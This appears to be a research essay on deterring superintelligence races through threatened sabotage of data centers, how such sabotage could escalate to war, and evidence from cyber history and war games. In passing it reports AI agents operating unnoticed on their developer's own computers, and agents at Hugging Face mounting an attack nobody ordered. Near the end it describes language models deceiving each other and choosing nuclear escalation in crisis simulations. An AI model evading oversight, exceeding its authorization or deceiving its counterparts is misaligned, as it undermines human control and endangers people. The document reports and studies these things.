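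Some of these conditions, such as keeping data centers vulnerable, go against what governments normally do with valuable assets. After Iran's drone strikes in the Gulf, the United Arab Emirates made plans to disperse and fortify its AI campus. Putting data centers in remote places could also make attacks more frequent, though less deadly, because leaders would find it easier to order an attack that killed nobody.

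### Delaney's version of the argument

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, restates the case for MAIM as three claims. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States is ahead and China feels threatened. He estimates the probability of each claim given that the earlier ones are true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
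| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops artificial superintelligence (ASI) | 70% |
| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

If the claims are true, sabotage or the threat of it will keep the United States from developing ASI alone. It would also follow that the safest likely path is for both countries to advance slowly under a continuing threat of sabotage, and that people who want the best outcome for the world should help bring this about.

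China's leaders could feel threatened if they believed their country would lose its power, even if they were wrong about nuclear deterrence. For now, they seem more interested in spreading AI through the economy than in racing to ASI. Delaney expects them to become more aware of the danger as AI improves, and thinks Chinese spies could follow American progress if the final advance took months or years. But even good spies might not help Beijing foresee what an unprecedented technology would do.

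The claim that China would attack relies on the commitment problem, since no American promise would bind a United States that had become all-powerful. *Demonstrating Restraint* uses game models to study whether a leading state could signal that it would not abuse such power. Delaney suggests that China might not attack, because it might fear retaliation or expect to catch up or steal the American model. Cyberattacks between great powers are already common, but missile attacks on civilian AI companies would break with all current practice. The estimate of 60 percent seems high, because a six-month delay is at the upper end of what covert sabotage could plausibly achieve.

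The United States might then back down, since most Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and China would probably accept limits on its own AI in return. But concessions made under attack can look weak, and China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Washington might think China was bluffing. Air strikes on nuclear programs also failed to make Iraq or Iran give in, though neither was offered equal limits on both sides, which might make a concession easier to accept.

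Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent for the descriptive conclusion. The same figures give a 17 percent chance that China's attacks cause a serious delay and the United States refuses to back down. So if the attacks worked, a dangerous confrontation would be about two-thirds as likely as an American concession. The 25 percent also covers only concessions made after an attack. Delaney notes that the United States might not race at all if it expected to be attacked and then to give in, but does not estimate how likely that is.

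### Would success be worth the risk?

Delaney compares a nuclear war caused by MAIM, a negotiated slowdown, and an unopposed American race to build advanced AI. Which is best depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would help developers keep AI under control, and how good a future shared with China would be.

Suppose a future in which people lose control of AI is worth 0, one after a nuclear war 0.1, a shared future with AI under control 0.9, and a future led by the United States with AI under control 1. If developers have a 50 percent chance of keeping control in a race and an 80 percent chance after a slowdown, the race is worth 0.5 and the slowdown 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If MAIM leads to the slowdown, it is better than racing as long as its chance of causing a nuclear war is below about 35 percent.

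If racing developers had a 70 percent chance of keeping control, the acceptable chance of nuclear war would fall to about 3 percent. People who agree about nuclear war can therefore disagree about MAIM if they differ on how hard AI is to control. This example assumes that racing could not itself cause a nuclear war, and including that risk would make MAIM look better.

### No clear trigger

Mazarr argues that AI development has no obvious point at which to attack. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could advance in steps too small to justify a war, a tactic known as salami slicing.

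Governments are likely to overestimate some of their rivals' AI projects and underestimate others. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and Washington mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence. American officials could also miss a real breakthrough, as they did before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its inexpensive R1 model in January 2025.

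Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that an intelligence recursion is a useful red line and that deterrence does not require a precise one. American generals have indicated that the United States would use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, but no rival seems eager to test the limit. Laws also work despite vague words such as "reasonable". States could clarify their limits through talks or, if necessary, small early acts of sabotage.

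This is a good defense of vague limits, but the examples involve events that would be obvious to everyone, such as a cyberattack that shut down the American power grid. Foreign governments could easily disagree, however, about whether a company's AI research had become fully autonomous. The company could keep a few people nominally in charge and say that it had not crossed the line.

MIRI also finds the plan for inspections circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to make the threat. Espionage could give them a starting point, though METR's researchers could not agree on the pace of Anthropic's progress even with inside access. MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of large amounts of compute. Rivals could see these more easily, but the limit would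 also delay useful AI.

### Too many targets

Mazarr objects that an attacker would have to hit hundreds of targets. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers that are hard to put underground because they are so large and hot. They add that most AI companies have poor security, and that powerful states could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years.

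The threat of sabotage works better against a single project than against a national program. A hacker who gets into the right company can interrupt its work without touching the country's other data centers. If the target is a national program, however, the government could move the work to other chips it already had. The threat of interruption is therefore believable, but a state would have to repeat the sabotage to keep a determined rival from finishing.

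### Racing to finish first

A state might respond to the threat by trying to build superintelligence before anyone could stop it. Mazarr points out that whoever got there first could then prevent the other side from attacking. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the country that finishes second has no credible second strike. MAIM's threat would therefore have to work before the leader finished.

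Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between the start of an intelligence recursion and ASI, which would give rivals time to act. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, express the requirement in terms of breakout time, the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Rivals have to detect the attempt and respond within that time.

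Suppose a foreign government needs four months to detect a recursion and two more to decide on and prepare an attack. It would have six months to spare if breakout took a year, but would be a month too late if breakout took five months. Four months may be an optimistic estimate for detection, since OpenAI needed 68 days to uncover what its own agents were doing on its own computers.

A very slow advance would cause a different problem for MAIM. Delaney points out that rivals might then keep up, so nobody would gain a decisive lead or have a strong reason to attack. MAIM is thus most plausible if the final advance is slow enough for rivals to notice but fast enough to make them fear a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is sound in that case, but nobody knows whether the advance will happen at that pace. The threat of sabotage could also make matters worse by giving developers a reason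 to hurry and hide their progress.

### Striking first instead of striking back

Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction (MAD), because states would always have to be ready to strike first instead of being able to strike back. Mazarr and RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM and MAD on seven points.

| What makes nuclear deterrence work | The situation with AI |
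|---|---|
| An attack is an unmistakable event | There is no clear line to respond to |
| States can see missiles coming | Projects may be hidden or hard to judge |
| The victim knows who attacked | Attackers may be hard to identify |
| The ability to retaliate survives | This is uncertain |
| Retaliation is very likely to succeed | Sabotage may fail |
| Weapons are unlikely to escape control | Developers could lose control of AI |
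| Both sides understand the arrangement | Few governments think this way yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison with nuclear weapons was only a teaching aid. MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, not on retaliating afterwards, so a state does not need to survive a first strike. They also argue that the risk of sabotage can deter a developer even if it could never identify the saboteur.

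This answers the points about retaliation and identifying the attacker, but projects are still difficult to see, judge and stop. Hendrycks and Khoja's position on attribution also conflicts with their idea that early sabotage can communicate a limit, because a developer that doesn't know who damaged its computers, or whether anyone did, cannot tell whose limit it has crossed.

AI Frontiers describes how each side might fear that a rival that believes superintelligence is close will attack, and conclude that it must attack first. But bombing a rival's data centers would not protect one's own, because the rival would still have its missiles and hackers. A nuclear first strike is tempting when it could disarm the enemy, which sabotaging an AI project normally could not do. The stronger temptation would be to attack before the rival's project was finished or better protected.

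Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. That comparison hardly supports their claim that MAIM would bring stability, because the attacks led to a long and costly war even though Iran had no nuclear weapons.

### Hardened projects

If cyberattacks and insiders stopped working, the attacker might have only missiles left. *Against racing to AGI* says this could happen if governments guarded important projects closely and large numbers of AI agents fixed flaws in the software. Deterrence would then depend on threatening to bomb data centers, and a state might fire missiles at a site because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model there. Delaney notes that China's long-range missiles do not seem to allow a strike that the United States would know was non-nuclear.

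Hendrycks and Khoja argue that hardening would take money and time away from research. They add that if a state hardened its project anyway and refused to negotiate, its rivals would know that it had hostile intentions and could consider "sober next steps". In defense of MAIM, a commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests that a state could threaten to attack a large underground data center while its rival was still building it.

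The reply does not remove the danger, since the next steps would probably include the missile strikes that the critics fear. Hardening would also not reliably reveal hostile intentions, because a company has good reasons to protect its models from criminals and terrorists, and this also makes sabotage by states harder. Barnett and Scher explain that security would have to be strong enough to keep dangerous AI from spreading to such groups, but weak enough for rival states to observe and disrupt the project.

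Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM might want American companies to stop short of level five on RAND's security scale, so that China could see what they were doing. It is hard to see how a company could strike that balance, or why its government would let it try. The companies are at about level three now, so espionage and cyberattacks remain possible, but MAIM would become more dangerous as their security improved.

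### Delay without an end to the race

Sabotage may delay a rival without stopping it. A MIRI essay describes tabletop exercises about superintelligence in which teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly. Both kept advancing, but more slowly. Espionage, cyberattacks and even missiles had not stopped AI development in any exercise the writer had seen, though the number of exercises was small.

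A related objection is that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop voluntarily. Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that giving up an AI program would leave a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage.

A simple formula shows when this argument holds. A state will race if:

(1 − p)G − C − pL > N

Here p is the chance that sabotage stops the project, G is the value of finishing it, C is what it costs, L is any further punishment that comes with the sabotage, and N is the value of not racing. The table uses G = 100 and C = 10.

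| Value of not racing (N) | Further punishment (L) | Chance of stopping the project needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90% |
| 0 | 40 | 64% |
| 50 | 0 | 40% |
| 50 | 40 | 29% |

If a state gets nothing by holding back, sabotage has to be at least 90 percent reliable to deter it. No known method is close to that reliable against a great power. Adding punishment lowers the required reliability, but MIRI warns that it would replace a fairly stable form of deterrence with a much more dangerous one. In this example, a good alternative to racing, such as a joint slowdown worth 50, lowers the requirement more than punishment does and carries less risk of war.

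Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM may not stop ASI. They hope it will delay the most dangerous development for some years, until states can agree on a system of verification. If a state insisted on racing, the threat of sabotage could still push it toward less risky methods and force it to spend money on defense. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that MAIM is useless, but it makes MAIM much less ambitious. Repeated delays would be worthwhile only if states used the time to reach an agreement, and sabotage could make them less willing to agree.

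Hendrycks and Khoja expect the opposite. They argue that states rarely accept inspections without a strong reason, which the threat of sabotage could provide, and that the ability to carry out the threat could enforce the agreement. The table partly supports them, since even moderately reliable sabotage can deter a state that has a better alternative to racing. But they still need to explain why a government under attack would trust its attacker enough to sign.

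### What the threat could still achieve

Barnett and Scher call a regime like MAIM "Threat of Sabotage". They compare it with an internationally agreed halt to dangerous AI development, a US government project to win the race, and today's light regulation.

| Scenario | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
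| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher's ratings are based on judgment. They rate the threat of sabotage better than an American race overall, but no better on the risk of war. They are unsure how long the threat would last, because each side might gradually fix the weaknesses that made sabotage possible. Even if neither country sought to dominate the other, both might build unsafe AI for economic reasons.

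They think states could make the regime more stable by getting a clearer view of each other's projects, preserving their ability to disrupt them, and lengthening breakout times. For example, states could ban AI data centers in bunkers or on submarines, or dismantle some of their data centers and chip factories. Such measures would bring the regime close to the "Off Switch" that Barnett and Scher prefer, an international system for monitoring AI development and halting it when necessary.

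*Against racing to AGI* argues that deterrence could also remove the reason to race. It models the race with a table of payoffs in which only their order matters. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A country therefore gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, but it should race if it expects the rival to.

Adding sabotage to this game shows how deterrence could help. If the threat of sabotage reduces the payoff from racing alone to 2, a country does better by holding back when its rival does. That is not enough to end a race in which neither trusts the other, because a country whose rival races still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. But if a country that held back could disrupt its rival's project, and this raised its payoff from 0 to more than 1, holding back would be the better choice whatever the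 rival did.

The threat of mutual sabotage can keep the peace only if both governments already believe in it. *Against racing to AGI* compares the danger that one does not to a nuclear crisis in which someone has not received the message. The paper also doubts that deterrence could last, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers make advanced AI without huge data centers. The time gained through deterrence could help researchers learn to control AI, but states might spend it building AI systems to use against each other, which could make those systems more likely to seek power. The paper concludes that deterrence deserves further study but does not endorse it in most circumstances.

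Some strategists, including Frelinger, Mueller and Mazarr, have since argued for resilience instead of mutual vulnerability. *AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 research agenda, ranks a national AI deterrence strategy tenth in importance and calls its absence a significant gap. That strategy would use threats such as economic sanctions to discourage other countries from stealing or sabotaging American AI. If it worked, China would lose much of the leverage that MAIM requires both sides to have.

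## How could an attack on AI lead to a wider war?

An attack on a rival's AI could grow into a wider war if the victim retaliated and each side kept responding to the other's strikes. Wildeford and Delaney think competition over superintelligence could cause confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, because the weapons might be more powerful and the rules of engagement would be much less clear. But nuclear powers have also fought each other and stopped. In May 2025 India and Pakistan exchanged air and missile strikes for four days, including some on air bases, and then agreed to a ceasefire. Whether a conflict over AI ended that way would depend on what each side hit and what it expected the other to do next.

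### Retaliation in kind

The mildest way to retaliate for sabotage is with more sabotage. If American hackers ruined a Chinese training run, China could ruin an American one, and each country would lose a few weeks of work. The exchange could easily end there, especially if both governments kept it secret, because their leaders would then face no public pressure to retaliate.

If the two sides attacked each other with missiles, they might disagree about what counted as an equal response, because the United States has much more compute. Suppose an American strike destroyed half of the AI chips in China, or about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. If China destroyed the same number in the United States, it would eliminate less than 6 percent of American compute. To eliminate half, it would have to destroy about 16 million, nearly nine times as many. Beijing might consider that fair, but Washington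 would see it as a huge escalation. China probably could not reach so many data centers with conventional weapons, so it might make up the difference by attacking something else, such as American bases in Asia.

China could also settle for a symbolic response. After the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar but gave warning first. Nobody died, and a ceasefire followed almost at once. But Iran was much weaker than the United States and had good reason to want the fighting to end. A great power that thought it was about to lose the AI race for good might not settle for a symbolic response.

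### Power grids and satellites

Data centers share electricity, water and communications with the people around them. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that attacks on them can therefore cause failures in other critical infrastructure. An attacker trying to stop one AI project might accidentally black out a city. A victim that could not reach the attacker's AI might cause a blackout deliberately, in retaliation. Either blackout could shut down hospitals and water pumps and kill people, and no government could keep it secret. Leaders would then be under much more pressure to use force than after a ruined training run.

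If an attack causes only a short blackout, the two sides have more chance to stop before a wider war. Russian hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, but operators restored it within hours. Destroying large transformers would do more lasting harm.

A country that expected missile strikes on its data centers might also jam or destroy the satellites that its enemy used to find targets. James Acton, a nuclear weapons expert at the Carnegie Endowment, warned in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that the United States could mistake an attack on its warning satellites for preparation for a nuclear strike. These satellites detect conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones, so an enemy might attack them to gain an advantage in a conventional fight. In its 2018 nuclear policy, the US government said it might consider using nuclear weapons after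 a significant attack on its warning systems.

Recent attacks on satellite networks and early-warning radars suggest that such attacks need not lead to nuclear use. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled part of a commercial satellite network. This also cut the remote connection to 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, but Germany did not respond with force. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to expect a Ukrainian nuclear attack to follow. China or the United States could reduce the danger by jamming satellites only temporarily and not interfering with those that warn of missile launches.

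### Data centers that also do military work

An attack meant to slow AI research might also disrupt the enemy's armed forces. The Pentagon's cloud program and its joint command network run on the same commercial power and servers as private industry, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025). The cloud program's suppliers are Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, four of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute.

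Suppose China struck several of the largest data centers run by American technology companies, and American commanders lost access to some of their intelligence and supply records. They would not know whether China wanted to delay an AI model or to blind them before a larger attack. As a precaution, they might send submarines to sea, disperse bombers and raise the alert level. China would see these movements and might conclude that the United States was preparing to strike back on a large scale. Each side could then take further precautions that looked to the other like preparations for war.

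This sequence could stop early if the military's programs moved to other data centers within minutes, as cloud services are designed to allow. The attacker could also immediately announce what it had hit and why, but the victim would have little reason to believe it. Keeping military work out of the buildings that train the most advanced models would be more reliable, but governments would have to arrange this before a crisis.

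### Blaming the wrong state

In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into Pentagon computers. Some officials suspected Iraq, but investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and an Israeli who had advised them. Hackers can also plant false clues, as Russian military hackers did when they disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea with software written to look like North Korean work.

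A third country that wanted to weaken both leaders in an AI race might sabotage one and plant evidence implicating the other. AI agents might even carry out an attack that no government had ordered, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Missiles are easier to trace than hackers because radar and satellites can follow them, but drones launched from trucks inside the victim's country might be no easier to trace than hackers.

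RAND's games suggest that officials would struggle to identify an attacker in time. In RAND's Robot Insurgency game, which it ran four times, players had to advise the president about a massive cyberattack that they could not attribute. *Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (Arnold, Doll and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven two-hour games whose players included former federal officials, academics and law students. The imagined adversaries on China's team stirred up American anger about AI and job losses, then physically attacked AI infrastructure. The players, acting as the president's senior security advisers, found it hard to tell protest from foreign influence and sabotage, and did not settle on a culprit or a response quickly enough.

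Responding slowly also helps prevent a wider war. The investigators in 1998 found the teenagers because they had a few weeks to look. Leaders can usually wait before responding to sabotage, because waiting a month does not make the damage to a training run any worse. They would be most tempted to act on a guess about who was responsible if they believed the suspected attacker was about to finish its own superintelligence.

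### A crisis over Taiwan

The United States and China are more likely to fight over Taiwan than over a data center, but each dispute could make the other more dangerous. If American export controls left China far behind in AI, Beijing might feel it had less to lose by attacking Taiwan, whose factories supply the United States. During a crisis over Taiwan, each government would probably interpret any failure at an AI company as the first attack of a war.

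In July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, held an exercise on such a crisis, which it describes in *Red Kraken*. Members of Congress from both parties played the US government, and a custom AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. The scenario was set in summer 2027, when a Chinese military exercise had effectively put Taiwan under quarantine and American intelligence detected preparations for a cyberattack. The agent used hacking to pressure Washington while keeping it unclear who was responsible.

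A quarantine lets both sides avoid escalating, because China can let ships through and the United States can escort them without firing. Avoiding escalation would be harder after American and Chinese forces had killed each other's sailors, and both governments would then have ordinary military reasons to bomb data centers. A government that wanted to keep an AI dispute separate from the wider conflict would have to hold back its hackers just when they might seem most valuable.

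### Fear of losing weapons or AI systems

A state may strike early because it fears that it will soon be unable to strike. A hacker who breaks into military networks to learn about an AI project might come across systems that control nuclear weapons. The victim could then worry that its missiles would not work when needed. It has no need to strike early as long as its submarines are safe, but its leaders would have to trust that their orders could still reach the submarines.

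Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested this fear in a war game with 580 players. All the teams faced the same crisis, but the researchers varied whether a team's own nuclear command was vulnerable to hacking and whether the team had a way into the enemy's. Teams that knew they were vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons. Teams with a way into the enemy's command system trusted that access too much and attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. Vulnerable teams were also inclined to automate their nuclear forces or let lower-ranking officers decide when to fire, which would make an accidental launch more likely.

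These findings suggest that a rival's confidence in its new AI might endanger a state more than the state's own fear does. Leaders who believed a superintelligence could disable the enemy's missiles might attempt a disarming strike, even if Fearon is right that no such strike can be reliable.

AI systems could create a similar pressure. Unlike nuclear weapons on submarines, which survive an attack, an advanced model is of little use once the data centers that run it are destroyed. A government with a new AI cyberweapon might therefore use it as soon as the first missiles arrived, or even before. Keeping copies of the model and spare chips elsewhere would ease this pressure, because the government would know it could still use the weapon later.

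### The American debate over striking Chinese data centers

The CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI*, whose lead author is former White House official Jacob Stokes, considers what a country might do if its rival had achieved AGI or was about to. It could try to sabotage the rival's systems by hacking or by sending people in. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes the report as saying that such cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". According to Dir.bg, a Bulgarian news site, the reason is that states already accept cyberattacks to some extent as normal behavior short of war.

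Stokes calls kinetic attack the last and most dangerous option. Bombing data centers would cross a threshold that the United States and China have not crossed.

The report makes nine recommendations, none of which is to attack. The closest is the exercise on when and how to intervene against a Chinese AGI project. Others are to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, and to set up diplomatic channels on AI with China as well as allies. At an online event, Stokes said government agencies should also work out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures.

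Press accounts made the report sound more like a call for military strikes. TechRadar ran a headline telling readers to bomb Chinese data centers, and its article said Stokes suggested "a rapid escalation" if cyberattacks fail. The article's own quotations don't support that, since they describe bombing as the riskiest choice, not the automatic next step. The report supposes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or exists, and makes no forecast, but Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, wrongly says it assumes AGI is inevitable.

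The headlines still had some basis, because the report does ask the government to study whether strikes on data centers would be feasible, including strikes before China had AGI. William Hartung, an arms analyst in Washington, replied that such an attack could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers. Studying an option may persuade officials to reject it, as happened with proposals to attack China's nuclear program in the 1960s. Whether the proposed exercise would do this depends on how realistically it portrayed China's response.

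Global Times, a nationalist newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It pointed out that several people connected with the think tank had served in government and warned that their ideas could become official policy. It also said the global digital order would collapse if any country's supercomputers or chip plants could count as a strategic threat.

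The newspaper reminded readers that both countries have nuclear weapons but did not say how China would retaliate. Its editorials are not government policy, and a newspaper can express outrage without committing anyone to act. But the response shows that even a proposal to study an attack can look hostile to the other side. A Chinese official who already suspected American intentions could now cite a published report to argue for hiding China's AI projects or preparing similar plans against American ones.

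### How states have answered cyberattacks

Good evidence supports Stokes's view that sabotage by hackers is less likely than bombing to start a war. In a survey experiment reported in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans about attacks on the United States that did the same damage by different means. Respondents were much less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear one.

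Military and political professionals seem to behave similarly in war games. Schneider also reviewed a series that the US Naval War College held from 2011 to 2016. The American teams hesitated to use force even in response to large cyberattacks, and mostly held back their own cyberweapons until conventional fighting had begun.

In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 and found that they rarely led to escalation. In 2017 the Russian malware NotPetya spread far beyond Ukraine and caused about $10 billion in damage, by an American government estimate. The United States responded with sanctions and criminal charges. Leaders have even used hacking to avoid bloodshed. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes and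 approved a cyberattack instead.

A partial exception came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using. But the two sides were already exchanging fire that weekend, and Hamas could not threaten Israel as one great power can threaten another.

### Would the restraint last?

States may have responded to cyberattacks with restraint mainly because the attacks have done limited damage. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from the University of Pennsylvania research center Perry World House, notes that cyberattacks have caused real harm but have never disabled a whole society, even in the war in Ukraine. Victims could repair their computers and carry on. That reason for restraint would not apply to an attack that seemed to decide which country would dominate the century.

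AI may also make cyberattacks more powerful. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), another report from CNAS, predicts that future AI systems will be able to run an entire cyberattack without human help, at a speed and scale that would make hacking far more useful in war. Evidence from attacks run by people would then be a poor guide to the effects of attacks run by AI.

Even if none of 272 operations had started a war, that would not prove the risk is small. The true risk could still be as high as about 1 percent per operation, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a state that had to sabotage its rival 50 times to keep it from finishing its AI would face about a 40 percent chance of war, if each operation carried the same independent risk. The historical operations were also mostly espionage and minor disruption, which states choose partly because they expect no violent response.

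On the other hand, Kreps and Schneider held the damage constant, so their result does not depend on cyberattacks being mild. People seem less eager for revenge when an attack is carried out by hacking, perhaps because there are no explosions to see. A country whose AI was sabotaged would also have practical reasons for restraint. Bombing the attacker would not bring back a lost training run, and it would invite missile strikes on the country's remaining data centers.

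Whether the victim retaliates depends largely on how its leaders see the delay. If they lose two months but expect to finish anyway, their best response is to improve security and keep going. If they think the attacker will use those two months to build a superintelligence, retaliation may seem like their last chance to prevent that. They would then be in the position of the declining state in Fearon's model, and the sabotage would have given them a new reason for war. The evidence on cyberattacks therefore supports Stokes's ranking for a single act of sabotage whose effects a rival can repair, but offers much weaker support for it in a campaign against a project that both governments consider vital.

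### Games with human players

War games are the only way to watch people make decisions about a situation that has never happened. They can reveal options that planners have overlooked and show how players misread each other. But they cannot measure how likely a war is, because the conditions are invented and the players' decisions have no real consequences. *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, explains that a game's results are only anecdotes unless the game is run like an experiment, many times and under controlled conditions.

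Organizers of crisis games can also cause the escalation they set out to study. In a game at William & Mary, an American university, an attack on industrial control systems led to a similar attack in return, then to an American blockade of China-bound shipping, and finally to a Chinese nuclear torpedo that killed 5,000 sailors on an aircraft carrier. The American team was cautious throughout, but the organizers guided the Chinese side toward violence. The game is therefore better evidence about how officials respond to a catastrophe than about how one would begin.

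Hacking is particularly hard to simulate. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, points out that the technology changes quickly and players' knowledge of it varies widely, which makes it hard to write a realistic scenario or compare results.

Intelligence Rising has the longest record of any game on AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, almost 200 hours in all. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, a full game takes four to five hours, and usually four teams play governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI.

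In the games, when one bloc was about to win, the losing bloc often used military force to stop it from deploying its AI. Players sometimes fought over Taiwan before the end of the game, but this did not determine the result, and disrupting the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time. Theft of model weights or secret methods was among the most common events. Companies generally ended up siding with their own governments. The best outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate, and often required an agreement that each government could keep its own political system.

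Gruetzemacher and colleagues became more worried about a war over AI as they ran more games. But their findings come from interviews with the three senior facilitators, not from a count of what happened in each game. The facilitators may remember the dramatic games best, and they also decide what follows from the players' choices. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team cut off all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. That may well be true, but it followed from a rule the designers had set, not from anything the Chinese team did.

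The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025. Players take the parts of governments, AI companies and the AI systems themselves, which may have goals of their own. In the written scenario, China steals an advanced American model, the two countries hack each other's projects, and the Pentagon draws up plans to strike Chinese data centers but does not carry them out in either of the two endings. The scenario is a story informed by the exercises and does not report how often players chose to attack. Most public accounts of the exercises come from individual players, one of whom thought the Chinese team could have been bolder.

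RAND designed its game Breakwater specifically to study attacks on a rival's AI. According to *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), RAND uses the game to examine when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. The report offers only initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. RAND could test Burdette and Demelash's theory of preventive attack by repeating the game many times and changing only what players believe about the pace of AI.

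An earlier set of crisis simulations, which CSIS ran in early 2023, randomly varied what players knew about how much AI the rival great power used in its national security work. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategies. This is a reason not to assume that AI will change how states behave in a crisis, but the players were considering AI as a tool for analysts and commanders and had no reason to think that the rival was about to become unbeatable.

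### Language models as crisis leaders

Researchers have also put AI models in charge of imaginary countries. The results matter because governments may use such models to analyze a crisis, even though seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Researchers can also have a model play the same crisis hundreds of times, which no group of officials will do.

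In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves, for a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides publicly announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident.

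The models often deceived each other. Threats led to escalation more often than they made the other side back down, and a few games included large-scale nuclear attacks. No model gave way or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence.

Deadlines had a striking effect. Some games had no time limit, while in others the models had to gain their objective by a certain turn. Payne's percentages imply the following records against the other two models.

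| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 was passive when it had plenty of time, but it became willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack as defeat approached. An AI race could impose the same kind of deadline on human leaders if they believed their rival would finish on a certain date. But this evidence comes from very few games, and differences between their scenarios may have mattered as much as the deadlines. It is also unclear how much the models resemble people. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier simulation of a US-China conflict in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

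Their own study, published in August 2026, is much larger. It covers about 380,000 answers from eight American and Chinese models to 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. The models had to pick from a fixed list of actions. In the escalation scenarios, the rate at which they chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Gemini chose not to escalate more often than any other model, in 58 percent of its answers, but was also the most likely to use nuclear weapons, in 1.9 percent.

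Jensen and colleagues also found that three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often when the prompt said that the country's survival was in danger and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. The two statements always appeared together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered. Seven of the models were most likely to choose nuclear options when advising North Korea.

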